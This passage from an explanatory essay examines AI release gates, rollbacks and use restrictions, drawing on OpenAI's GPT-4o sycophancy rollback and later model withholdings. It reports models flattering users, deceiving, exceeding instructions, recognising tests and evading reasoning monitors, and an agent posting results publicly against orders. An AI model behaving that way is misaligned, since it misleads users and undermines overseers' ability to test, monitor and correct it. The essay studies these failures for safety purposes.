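Approval rises from 68% to 76%, but the share of right answers falls from 70% to 65%. Adding users to the trial would only make the company more certain of the eight-point rise. To find the fault, it would have to measure something that training had not used, such as how often the model agrees with a false statement.

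In the release gate, only the expert testers' judgment did not depend on user approval or an existing test. But their unease was hard to act on, because experts also dislike harmless changes. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of a serious fault. That may not justify cancelling the update, but it easily justifies waiting a few days to find out what is bothering the testers and write a test for it, particularly with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI gave that user figure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, where it also admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

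OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI had expected this update to be minor and had not announced it in advance, but said it would now announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

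### Withholding a model because of its behaviour

By 2026 some of these promises had visibly changed OpenAI's practices. Its safety report on an incremental October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on deception and obeying restrictions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on replayed staff sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

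OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

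Every new version of a model has to be tested again before release, because a good result for one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI had built a test from an earlier incident to see whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Less than a month after the GPT-6 Astra system card came out, OpenAI withheld that model's successor for exceeding its instructions. Withholding it was progress, because in 2025 the company had released an update despite doubts about its behaviour.

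### Models that recognise tests

A gate also relies on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the next Astra model in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 1.6%. If a new version recognises 60% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.8%, even though it misbehaves just as often in ordinary use. This makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, where the new models score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Equal scores could hide a decline if the new models behave better when they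 suspect a test. Nothing published establishes that this happened, and the new models did worse on two tests of whether they mention obstacles that blocked their work, so they did not simply behave well whenever they were tested.

Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional benchmark tasks are. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all tasks from conventional coding benchmarks as tests. A model better at recognising tests might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so the company has to repeat this comparison for each new model.

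### Restricting use instead of rolling back

Rolling back fixes a fault only if an earlier version lacks it. Otherwise, the developer can restrict who uses the system or where they use it while looking for a repair.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, restricted its service in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The correction removed only the risky use, and the cars continued to drive on city streets. This was the second such pause of the year, which suggests that lifting a restriction needs its own release gate.

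OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar restriction on one of the company's own models, which could work alone for very long periods and which a limited number of employees were using. OpenAI paused access because the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not covered. The company then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

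Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. The several weeks without a serious incident after access returned are better evidence, but they cover only limited use.

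### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an update does not undo what people have already done because of the system's answers. Someone who quit a job on April 26 because ChatGPT praised the idea would still have had no job on April 29. Restoring the old model also does not reverse payments an agent has made, recall emails it has sent or recover files it has deleted, so actions like these need approval or a delay before they take effect.

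Published information is just as hard to withdraw. OpenAI's long-running model had found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. It was told to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but it posted the result on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. A model is also hard to withdraw once a company publishes its weights, because the company cannot make people delete their copies.

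The faulty version also affects the data and settings used for later corrections. Users rated its answers, it may have saved notes, and the company may have adjusted filters and confidence curves to suit it. If the company later trains on all its ratings, the thumbs-up that flattering answers earned during those few days will push the next model toward flattery. Developers should therefore label every rating, stored note and setting with the model version it relates to, so that they can set the affected data aside.

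Restoring the old version also brings back the faults that the update had fixed. OpenAI's rollback removed the fresher data and the better use of memory along with the flattery. Developers who release changes separately can withdraw only the harmful one, but separate releases would not have exposed OpenAI's problem, which by its account arose from the combination of changes.
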